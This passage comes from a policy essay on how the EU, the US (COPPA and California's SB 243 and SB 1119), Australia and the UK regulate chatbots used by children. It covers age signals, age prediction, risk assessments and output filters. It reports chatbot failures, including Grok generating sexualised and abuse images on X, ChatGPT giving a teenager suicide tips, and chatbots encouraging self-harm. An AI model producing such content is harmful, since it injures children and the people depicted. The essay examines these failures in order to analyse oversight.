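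The choice of category also affects children more directly, because Article 28 does not apply to search engines. It requires online platforms that children can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the article advise platforms not to switch chatbots on automatically for minors or encourage minors to use them. A social network can easily follow this advice for a built-in chatbot, but it is harder to apply to ChatGPT, because a child who opens ChatGPT has already chosen to talk to a chatbot.

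If custom GPTs make part of ChatGPT a platform, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, Article 28 would cover that part. In the rest of ChatGPT, the Act protects children mainly through the risk assessment, which is required only because ChatGPT is so large. The homework chatbot's developer would not have to assess these risks with 50,000 users, even if the chatbot searched the whole web.

### The Commission's case against X over Grok

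The Commission could investigate Grok's use on X without first deciding what kind of service Grok is, because X was already a very large online platform and had to assess the risks of whatever it built into its service. X had been adding Grok features since 2024, including ones that generate text and images and give context for users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

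The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January 2026 into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, including sexualised images of real people and possible child abuse material, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a separate risk assessment before deploying Grok functions with a critical impact. The case could clarify when a change to a generative system requires a new assessment, although adding an image editor is a much clearer example of such a change than updating a model.

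Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle says people then used Grok to generate and spread at least 23,000 such images on X. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

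Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok, which comes in three variants, because it is either part of X's own service or a related system. X could argue that it left Grok out because it is a separate product, but Vergnolle's argument is convincing for the version that answers users' posts, since the pictures appeared on X itself. If the Commission also accepts the argument for versions outside X, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that ChatGPT's conversations are unrelated to its search function.

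The EU duties may also reach further into private use than the UK duties that Ofcom is applying to X. Article 34 covers harm related to gender-based violence and to people's well-being, as well as the spread of illegal content. If a man uses Grok on X to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the picture to himself, X could still have to treat that use as a risk.

Vergnolle described the investigation as undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. In July, the Commission had approved X's plan to reverse violations of the Act (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)), but the Grok case remained open. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

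### Banning systems that undress people

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems from generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. According to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026), anyone who supplies or uses such a system can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

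This rule avoids the questions that made ChatGPT hard to classify, because it applies regardless of whether the system is a platform or a search engine and how many users it has. If a man uses a system without proper safeguards to make a fake nude image of his colleague, the system is prohibited and its provider is breaking the law by offering it, even if he never shares the image.

No provider of a general image generator could prove that it complied with a literal ban on nudification. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) describes a more workable standard, under which providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. A regulator can examine these safeguards before anyone is harmed. But "adequate" leaves the same uncertainty about failure rates as the Digital Services Act does,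 and a filter that stops 99% of attempts may be inadequate if people make a million of them.

Consent is another difficulty because it is not visible in a photograph. A model who hires someone to edit her own pictures and a man who uploads a colleague's holiday snap may send the software very similar files. A cautious provider will probably block realistic nudity of any identifiable person, including some images that the law allows. This seems reasonable because it prevents a serious harm, but the same approach would suit subjects such as war or self-harm poorly, since many of the answers a filter would block are useful to children.

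Enforcement has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Those companies can remove apps and advertisements, but they can't take down websites hosted elsewhere.

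Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. For X, enforcement was probably the bigger problem, since the Digital Services Act already required X to assess Grok. But even vigorous enforcement by the Commission would have done little about a nudification site with a few hundred thousand users, because such a site is far below the threshold for Articles 34 and 35, and if its users keep their pictures to themselves, there may be nothing public to report.

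## Knowing the user's age: COPPA and age signals

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 British children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Among the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives 64% for adults and reports that 35% of the children who use chatbots use them daily. It gives the 81% for ages 11 to 17, but the headline of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) fits the wider age range better.

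Of the children who used chatbots, 53% used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. That 9% is about 7% of all the children online. The survey can't show whether any children in this group came to harm.

The developer of the homework chatbot can assume a user is a child. The operator of a general chatbot often can't tell a ten-year-old from her father, so it doesn't know whose questions need a gentler answer. COPPA, the US children's privacy law, also uses age, but to decide when a company needs a parent's permission to collect data.

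### What COPPA requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces COPPA through regulations known as the COPPA Rule. According to FTC staff guidance, a company covered by the Rule must tell parents of children under 13 what it collects and get their "verifiable" consent. It must also let parents see and delete their child's information, which it may keep only as long as necessary. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. American companies owe these duties to foreign children too.

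COPPA does not rate or restrict content. Once the girl's mother agrees to let the homework chatbot store her daughter's questions, the chatbot can describe a shrapnel wound in any detail without breaking COPPA.

Personal information includes names, addresses, photographs, recordings of a child's voice, and identifiers used to recognise a user over time. It also includes other information about a child that the company combines with an identifier. A question about trenches is not personal information by itself, but "my grandad was a soldier and I cry about him" probably is once the company stores it under the girl's email address.

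A chatbot's developer has little control over what it collects. A form that asks for a favourite colour will mostly receive colours, but a child can type anything into a chat box, and the FTC counts information that a child volunteers as collected. *Talking to machines*, a study by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 32% of children who had used an AI assistant or companion had shared personal or potentially sensitive information with it. Even a developer who never asks for names will receive them, so in practice a chatbot for young children needs parental consent from the start.

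Under a narrow exception for voice, a company can record a child's spoken question without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer the question, collects no other personal information and deletes the recording immediately. A talking homework chatbot could qualify, but not if its developer kept the recordings to improve speech recognition.

### When a service is "directed to children"

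The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children under 13 by considering its subject matter, visual content, animated characters, child-oriented activities, music, language, advertising and the age of any models. It also considers who uses the service and whom the company intended it for, and no single factor is decisive.

The answer determines what the company may do about age.

| Kind of service | Whom it must treat as under 13 | May it turn away under-13s? |
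|---|---|---|
| Directed mainly to children, such as the homework chatbot | Every user | No |
| "Mixed audience": directed to children, but not mainly | Users who say they are under 13, if it asks everyone | No |
| General audience | Users it actually knows are under 13 | Yes |

Most of the factors are fixed features an investigator can inspect. A dress-up game shows everyone the same dolls, so an investigator can take a screenshot of them. The homework chatbot is also an easy case, because its developer advertises it to primary schools.

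Suppose instead that the girl opens a general chatbot and asks it to be Pip, a hedgehog detective who talks in rhyme. For the next hour, the service has a cartoonish character, a child's game and very simple language. Meanwhile, her father is using the same chatbot to compare mortgages, and the FTC's guidance lists finances and home ownership as traditionally adult subjects. An investigator who opens the chatbot sees neither conversation, only an empty text box.

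COPPA can also apply to part of a service. Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), if part of a general service is directed to children, the operator must treat all visitors to that part as children, unless children are not its main audience. If the chatbot company had designed and illustrated Pip the hedgehog and put the character in a menu, Pip would be such a part. But the girl invented Pip, who exists only in her conversation. The company has not directed anything to children, so the chatbot probably remains a general-audience service even if it plays many such characters.

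This is a sensible reading of the words, and the FTC's position supports it. The Commission says a service does not become child-directed merely because it contains material suitable for children. But anyone who read the transcript would think the service was entertaining a child, and COPPA would still treat it as not directed to children, just as it would a mortgage website.

Evidence about the audience may not change the result. Britain has roughly 8 million children aged 8 to 17 and 55 million adults. If 81% of those children and 64% of the adults use chatbots, about one user in six is a child, and many of those children are over 12. American figures will differ, but a chatbot can be very popular with children while adults make up most of its users. The FTC sets no percentage at which an audience becomes a child audience.

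The 2025 amendments added examples of evidence that suit chatbots better because they don't change from one conversation to the next. These include marketing plans, statements to consumers or third parties, reviews, and the ages of people who use similar services. If a company tells investors that its general-purpose chatbot is popular in primary schools, the FTC can use that statement as evidence without reading any chats.

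### Does the company know that a child is in Year 5?

If the general chatbot is not directed to children, COPPA applies only when its operator has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Suppose the girl types "I'm in Year 5", which in England means she is nine or ten. In response, the model immediately chooses easier words and leaves out the shrapnel, but no employee reads the conversation.

FTC staff have considered a similar case, in which a child posts personal information on an online forum and mentions her age. The operator may lack actual knowledge of her age if nobody in the organisation is aware of the post. It may have that knowledge if it monitors posts, if a responsible employee sees this one, or if a parent points it out. By analogy, the chatbot company probably lacks actual knowledge that the girl is in Year 5, even though its product has just changed an answer in response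 to that fact.

An older FTC guide, archived in 2013 and also called *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, supports the opposite conclusion. It says that asking for, "or otherwise collecting", information that establishes that a visitor is under 13 triggers the consent requirement. A chatbot company collects every message, so on a literal reading the girl's remark would be enough. The forum guidance is more specific and seems the better guide, but it was written with posts that sit unread on a server in mind, and a chatbot processes every word in order to reply.

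The company's position gets weaker as its software does more with the remark. Many chatbots save facts about a user for later conversations, and a saved note reading "user is in Year 5" looks much more like a company record than a line in a long transcript does. If the company runs a classifier to find young users and labels her account "under 13", it would be hard to argue that it does not know, because it built the classifier to find out and its other systems act on the label.

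A company would also be wrong to treat every such remark as knowledge that the user is a child. The girl's father might type "explain it as if I'm in Year 5", and a teacher might paste in a pupil's essay. A company could avoid the problem by never looking for signs of age, and COPPA gives it some reason to do so. But it would then be unable to adjust its answers for children, which matters more to the girl than who stores her questions.

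### Consent to train AI on children's data

The 2025 amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes earlier dates for some duties of the FTC's "safe harbor" programmes, which are industry schemes for complying with COPPA.

The most important COPPA change for generative systems concerns training. The FTC explained that giving a child's personal information to another company to train AI is not integral to a service, so the operator needs separate parental consent for it. A mother can let a homework chatbot store her daughter's questions but refuse to let other companies train models on them.

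This matters to the small developer who rents a model from a large AI company, because every question the girl asks goes to that company. If the AI company uses the text only to produce the answer, it is probably helping to run the service. If it also trains its next model on the text, the developer needs the separate consent. The FTC requires operators of child-directed apps to find out what every third party collects through them, so not knowing about the training is no excuse.

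The separate-consent rule does not cover a company that trains its own model on children's chats, because the company does not disclose the chats to anyone. The company still has to tell parents how it uses the data and get their general consent. A large company may therefore need only one consent where a small developer would need two for the same use of a child's chats.

A parent can have a child's information deleted. This works well for a stored chat, but it does not remove the chat's effect on a model that has already trained on it. In a 2022 settlement over an app, the FTC required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built with children's data. Destroying a large language model at one family's request would be extremely expensive, so consent before training protects the child much better than deletion afterwards.

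One non-profit suggested to the FTC that the COPPA Rule should address AI techniques for keeping children engaged, particularly chatbots. The FTC declined to regulate specific engagement techniques because the suggestions it had received were few, varied and general. It also dropped a proposal to restrict some notifications that prompt children to use a service, partly because of free speech concerns. The amended Rule therefore has no specific provision against a companion chatbot that makes a nine-year-old feel guilty about saying goodbye.

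### Investigations and lawsuits

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain what they had done to evaluate the safety of their companion chatbots and to limit harm to children and teenagers. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025). The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, and they don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. The FTC was right to ask how the companies measure, test and monitor harm, because outsiders can't see this.

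COPPA can be expensive for general-audience services. In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle the US Justice Department's claims that it had illegally collected information from children under 13 (Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*). Because the claims concerned data, a similar case against a chatbot company would not need to show that the chatbot had said anything harmful.

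State attorneys general have used laws other than COPPA to pursue harm from the conversations themselves. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing. These laws also protect teenagers, whereas COPPA covers only children under 13.

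### Age signals from phones and app stores

An app's age rating is the same for everyone who installs it, while an age signal lets the app adapt to the user's age. Apple's *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025) announced a tool for this called Declared Age Range.

Suppose a parent sets up a girl's Apple account with her date of birth. When she opens a chatbot app, the app can request her age range from the phone. The parent has set such requests to "Always", "Ask First" or "Never". If sharing is allowed, the app receives a range such as "under 13" but not her birthday. The developer can then add that range to the model's hidden instructions, switch on a stricter output filter or turn off some features, even if the girl never mentions her age or school year in the chat.

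The law requires more in some places. Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* says that in certain regions developers will receive a user's age category, how it was established (such as by credit card or government ID), and a notice when a parent withdraws consent.

Keller and Heckman's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age-Verification Technology* notes that several US states have passed laws requiring companies to check ages before allowing access to certain apps and services. In 2025, Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws that require app stores to establish users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and send the age category to the developer. Utah set May 2026 as the start date for its main duties, and Louisiana set July 2026. Texas had planned to start on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge blocked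 its law in December 2025 on free speech grounds, and the state appealed. California's law, as passed in 2025, instead requires operating systems to ask for a user's age during device setup, starting on 1 January 2027.

Some of these laws also require a parent's consent when an app changes significantly, and Apple provides a tool for requesting it. Developers can use a change in the app's age rating to trigger the request. A new model on the developer's server would not change the rating, so parents might never get the request.

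### How a signal creates knowledge

Once the phone has told a general chatbot that the girl is under 13, the company will struggle to claim that it does not know. FTC staff have said that if websites adopted a standard signal to tell advertising networks that they are directed to children, a network that received the signal would have actual knowledge, whether or not an employee looked at it. That guidance concerns websites, but a signal about one child seems at least as clear. California's law goes further and, for its own purposes, treats a developer who receives a signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range.

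Receiving the signal does not break COPPA. In the 2025 amendments, the FTC explained that age information from a reliable third-party platform is not personal information collected from a child. But once the company has the signal, it must get parental consent to collect the girl's chats, or stop collecting them and delete what it has.

A parent who lets Apple share an age range has consented only to that. An app store can collect COPPA consent for a developer, but the parent must receive a notice explaining what the developer collects, and entering an account password is not enough to prove that a parent is present. Many parents will presumably think that tapping "Always" to share the age range is all they need to do.

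If a parent sets age sharing to "Never", the app cannot infer that the user is a child, because an adult may also decline to share an age. A developer who would rather not know a user's age can choose not to request the age range wherever the law allows.

### Checking age without breaking the privacy law

A company with no age signal can ask users their age, but some children lie. FTC staff require a mixed-audience service to ask neutrally, for instance by letting users enter any month and year of birth, without warning that under-13s will miss out on features. The staff also say a service can't set a maths problem instead, since some children can solve hard ones and some adults can't. A child with a chatbot could now solve nearly all of them. A general-audience operator that chooses to ask neutrally may rely on the answer, even if it is false, until it learns otherwise.

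Stronger age checks used to create a legal problem. A selfie can help software estimate age, but a photograph of a child is personal information, so the company would need a parent's consent before it knew whether the user was young enough to require it. An industry group asked for an exception in the 2025 amendments, but the FTC did not add one.

On 25 February 2026, the FTC announced that it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience or mixed-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine users' ages. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a company must use the information only for that purpose, keep it no longer than necessary, give users clear notice, ensure that both it and its contractors protect the data, and choose a reasonably accurate method. It must also comply with the COPPA Rule "in every other respect", according to Davis Polk. Christopher Mufarrige,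 head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, called age-verification tools "some of the most child-protective technologies to emerge in decades" in a statement quoted by Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Signals Relaxed COPPA Enforcement for Age-Verification Technologies*.

Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) describes the statement as a first step towards resolving the conflict, which is about right, because the FTC has only made a promise about how it will use its discretion and hasn't changed the Rule. States can also enforce COPPA, and the FTC's promise doesn't bind them. An FTC workshop in January previewed possible amendments, which would give companies more certainty.

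### Predicting age, and how often it goes wrong

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as their stated age, how long the account has existed, and the times of day when it is active. ChatGPT applies its teenage settings if the user is probably a minor. An adult misclassified as a minor can restore the adult version by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

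The share of wrong decisions depends heavily on how many users are minors. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to people under 18. If the software catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it restricts 90 minors and 45 adults. One in three restricted users is then an adult, and ten minors still get the adult version. With a billion users and the same rates, the software would restrict 45 million adults and miss 10 million minors.

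Estimating age from a face has a similar problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024, and the best had an average error of about three years on a set of visa photographs. If errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average size of 3.1 years, the software would classify a ten-year-old as 13 or older about 22% of the time, and a child of twelve and a half about 45% of the time. These figures are rough, because real errors vary with age, lighting and the face itself.

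A company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Under the same assumptions, if it treated everyone who looked under 16 as a child, it would miss only about 6% of ten-year-olds but restrict about 30% of eighteen-year-olds. The FTC's phrase "reasonably accurate" does not specify which error matters more.

Age prediction also fits COPPA awkwardly. ChatGPT's software predicts whether users are under 18, but COPPA protects only those under 13, so a correct prediction does not establish that COPPA applies. If software estimated a 70% chance that a user was under 13, the company would have good reason to be careful, but that is hardly actual knowledge. The FTC's guidance gives no probability at which an estimate counts as actual knowledge.

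In late 2025, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers, Character.AI went further than adjusting its answers and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By October 2026 its parent company was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general had filed a notice asking for protections in any sale. The attorneys general regard Character.AI's limits on minors as voluntary and incomplete, and warn that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company also holds years of private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, which may be among its most valuable assets to a buyer.

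### Privacy, misjudged adults and shared tablets

Age checks can require everyone to hand over sensitive information to protect a minority. In its 2025 paper, Apple makes this argument against laws that would require app stores to verify ages. It says that a shop selling alcohol checks buyers' IDs, but a shopping mall doesn't ask people who only want the food court for their date of birth. It adds that many American children have no government ID, so their parents would have to supply even more documents, and that some users might switch to the open web.

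Apple has an obvious interest in avoiding the work, but its point about data is fair. The analogy fits chatbots poorly because a general chatbot is both the food court and the off-licence, and a child can move from one to the other by asking a different question. A parent's declaration on a child's account is a reasonable compromise because it reveals only an age range and requires no ID from anyone else, although it is only as accurate as the information the parent enters.

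Ambrose (2026) objects more broadly in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and says that many copy ineffective ideas for regulating social media, including age verification and outright bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. But parental controls also depend on someone telling the service which user is the child, so the disagreement is over who should supply the age and how much proof to require.

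Some parents will object to the restrictions themselves. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, raises this objection to a federal bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A family might reasonably want its mature twelve-year-old to read frank answers about the Holocaust. Unlike a fixed legal minimum age, an age signal can allow this if parents can change how the chatbot responds to it.

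When a system mistakes an adult for a minor, the harm depends on what happens next. A novelist whose chatbot refuses to continue a torture scene until she uploads a selfie loses some time and a little privacy. A company could tolerate a fair number of such errors if proving one's age were quick, but it would need much stronger evidence to lock someone out completely. Mistakes are also harder to correct for adults who have no ID or whose faces the software judges badly.

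Shared devices are harder to deal with. If the family tablet belongs to the girl's father, every app on it will receive a signal that the user is an adult, even when she is the one using it. A wrong signal may be worse than none, because the developer might stop looking for other evidence. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) notes that companies have built chatbots into platforms that children already know, so a child may not need to install anything or open her own account.

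The conversation itself can suggest that the user is a child. If someone on an adult's account asks for help with Year 5 spellings, the chatbot could answer as if to a child for the rest of that conversation and leave the account's settings alone. If a parent had asked the question instead, they would lose very little. The company doesn't need to keep a record of the child's age, and the approach works even if the child never fills in an age screen. However, it depends on children sounding like children, which many teenagers take care to avoid.

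### A correct age and an unsuitable answer

An accurate age signal improves the text the model starts from, but the model can still answer badly. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts and found that few replies about depression named a crisis hotline after the teenage settings launched. Because the tests used teenagers' accounts, a missing age signal does not explain this result.

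Age ranges are also broad. "Under 13" covers both a five-year-old who believes the chatbot is alive and a twelve-year-old writing an essay on the Somme. A ten-year-old who is fascinated by field hospitals and one who has just lost her brother in an accident need different answers to a question about shrapnel, but an age range can't distinguish them.

A child's needs can also change within a conversation. Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a pupil who finishes a maths exercise with a chatbot and then asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. The pupil's age is the same for both questions, but a chatbot that explains fractions well to a ten-year-old may still give that child poor advice about the friend.

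## Regulating the system instead of each output

A chatbot can answer a ten-year-old badly even when its operator knows the user's age. A law can try to improve the answers by regulating the system that produces them: the model, its hidden instructions, its output filters, the features around the chat, and the company's procedures for finding and fixing faults. The regulator judges whether the company built, tested and monitored the system properly. A single gruesome reply is evidence of a possible fault, but it does not automatically mean the company broke the law.

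Legislators have four main ways to regulate the system instead of each output. They can require tests before release, require output filters, require companies to collect reports of failures and correct the causes, or ban a capability or behaviour. California uses versions of all four in two laws on companion chatbots.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first law, SB 243, in October 2025. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". This covers more than products sold as companions, since a general assistant that chats with a lonely boy every evening can do the same. The homework chatbot is a borderline case. A video game character is exempt only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct,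 so a character that improvises as freely as Fortnite's Vader might not qualify. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies are trying to shape state laws to exclude some of their key products.

Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports that it passed 39 to 0 in one chamber and 64 to 4 in the other. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027.

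### Tests before release

Under SB 1119, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), an operator must assess the risks of a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot before offering it to Californians. These risks include reasonably foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. The operator must then take reasonable measures against the risks it identifies.

The testing duty is weaker than it sounds. The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm and describe the methods, but the law does not set a number of tests or a maximum failure rate. The law also measures psychological harm by the effect on "a reasonable child", though a girl preoccupied with her weight may react much worse than most children to the same advice.

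California's law deals with updates better than the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a new risk assessment before a company deploys certain "functionalities". California's definition of a substantial modification includes any update that materially changes the chatbot's "functionality or performance". A new model behind the same chat window can therefore count, even if it adds no features.

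Large operators must also pay for an independent audit by 2029, or before their first release if that is later, and then every two years. They need another audit before releasing a modification that they have assessed as riskier for children.

### Output filters

A developer can filter the child's message before it reaches the model, the model's reply before it reaches the child, or both. A typical filter scores each text and blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones. A filter can stop a bad reply that the model has already produced, whereas a hidden instruction only makes such a reply less likely.

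Filters work best when the harm is visible in a single reply. "You could skip lunch today" is ordinary advice for someone who has eaten a large breakfast, but it may be dangerous for someone who has sent forty messages about wanting to be thinner. A filter that checks only the latest reply can't distinguish these cases.

SB 243 comes close to requiring a filter. Companion chatbots may engage with users only if their operators maintain a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Operators must publish details of the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Read literally, the rule would prevent a chatbot from describing the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet*. SB 1119's additional rule for children is better drafted because it concerns statements that "promote" suicide or self-harm. Neither law specifies how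 often the protocol must succeed.

### Incident reporting and correction

When someone reports a bad reply, the developer can try to reproduce it, find the cause, change the system and check that the change has not made other answers worse. The developer can also add the conversation to its tests so that the fault does not return in a later model.

SB 1119 requires operators to accept incident reports directly from third parties, such as teachers or researchers. California's Attorney General must set up a separate complaints system by 2028. But the law sets no deadline for investigating a report or fixing the fault. Google's policy for generative apps is more explicit than the law about using reports to improve filtering.

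From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. These will be hard to interpret. If referrals doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, the chatbot might have become better at recognising distress, more distressed people might be using it, or it might have twice as many users. The law limits the reports to referral counts and protocols, so they won't include the number of users or conversations.

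Regulators can learn more by asking their own questions. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and self-harm (eSafety Commissioner, *eSafety requires providers of AI companion chatbots to explain*, 2025). The answers revealed gaps in safeguards against generating child sexual abuse material and in responses to mental health crises (Biometric Update, *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*). An outside tester could have found some of these failures but would have struggled to learn which safeguards the companies had never built.

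### Bans on a capability or behaviour

California first considered a much stricter rule. CalMatters (2025) reports that AB 1064, a 2025 bill, would have required companies to show that chatbots for children were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child, for instance by encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, said in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill would still have allowed educational tools.

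She may have been right about narrow tools, but a fluent general chatbot would have had great difficulty passing, because clean tests can't prove that a failure is impossible. The word "foreseeably" helps a little, but researchers have published so many examples of chatbots encouraging self-harm that any developer can foresee another.

SB 1119 instead requires "reasonable measures to prevent" fourteen kinds of behaviour towards children. They include expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging a child from taking breaks, and encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot. This wording allows for some failures. Some of the behaviours are easy to test. For example, a reviewer can see whether a chatbot claims to have feelings. Others need more judgement, such as praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Two teachers could easily disagree about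 how much praise a nervous child needs for a short poem.

The law's default settings are much easier to check. Unless a parent changes them, a child gets no push notifications, at most one hour in a session and at most two hours a day. Memory of earlier conversations is also off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. An investigator can check the time limits with a clock, whichever model the operator uses. Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and the time limits might reduce this if the child starts a new conversation after the break instead of resuming the old one.

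An operator that breaks the law faces penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue under some of the law's provisions, but only if the child suffered actual harm.

### Australia's codes and its new duty of care

Australia started with industry codes. In September 2025, its regulator registered six codes on material unsuitable for children, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million (AEI's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots*, 2025). Since 9 March 2026, these codes have required companion chatbots, among other services, to check ages (MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites*, 2026).

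On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that it sets minimum safety standards for online services, explicitly names AI chatbots among them, and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the law replaces the industry codes, requires annual risk assessments and lets users sue companies for harm. Because the law names chatbots, Australia avoids having to ask whether users can see one another's content, as the UK does, or whether ChatGPT is a search engine, as the EU does.

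The House of Representatives had amended the bill in October to cover companion behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes wording aimed at chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and fosters a child's dependence on the chatbot in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* points out that the amendment does not ban children from using chatbots.

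Dependence is a harm that no review of single outputs could find. "I'm always here if you want to talk" is a kind thing to tell a child once. To measure dependence, a company would have to look at months of use and check, for example, whether the child talks to the chatbot for longer each evening and how often it suggests talking to a friend. Even then, the company couldn't easily tell whether the chatbot had replaced the child's friends or the child had started using it because he had none.

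UTS (2026) considered the draft law's idea of a safe online environment too narrow to cover risks to elections or fundamental rights, which the EU law addresses. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028.

### Product safety law as a model

Some British politicians want harmful chatbots kept off the market, as Caroline Dinenage argued in the Commons. Product safety law already works roughly this way for toys. Before selling a toy, the manufacturer assesses its hazards, tests it against a standard and keeps records. The manufacturer may have to recall the toy if a hazard appears later.

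The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers update product safety rules through regulations, but it defines a product as a tangible item. If Kumma the teddy bear and a homework chatbot on a website ran on the same model and both told a child where to find matches, product regulations could apply to the bear but not to the website, because only the bear is tangible.

Parliament could widen the definition, but it would then have to decide which of the many other kinds of software to include. Ministers could also copy the procedure into the rules for AI services they are now consulting on. But those rules can only address illegal content and certain offences, so they couldn't require a test for gruesome but lawful answers about the trenches.

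### A test standard for the homework chatbot

None of these laws sets a limit on how many bad answers a system may give. A standard for a homework chatbot used by children aged 7 to 11 might set one as follows (all figures are invented).

| Part of the standard | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 1,000 conversations, starting from questions that children wrote in class with their parents' consent |
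| Difficult prompts | 3,000 conversations about self-harm, abuse, dieting and similar subjects, newly written for each full test |
| Sensitive but suitable prompts | 500 conversations about subjects such as puberty, same-sex parents and the Holocaust |
| Length | 20 turns, but 200 turns in one conversation out of ten |
| Maximum failures | Graphic injuries in 4 of the 1,000 ordinary conversations; encouragement of self-harm in none of the 3,000 difficult ones; needless refusals in 10 of the 500 sensitive ones |
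| Retesting | 300 new difficult conversations after any change to the model, instructions or filter; the full test every year and after any failure in the short one |
| Marking | Software screens everything; two teachers or child psychologists independent of the developer read whatever it flags and 300 other conversations |

The markers first need to agree on what counts as a failure. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Shrapnel tore through skin and bone, and many men died before anyone could reach them." One teacher might call this graphic, and another an honest sentence about war. More tests would show how often the chatbot writes such sentences, but not whether a nine-year-old should read them.

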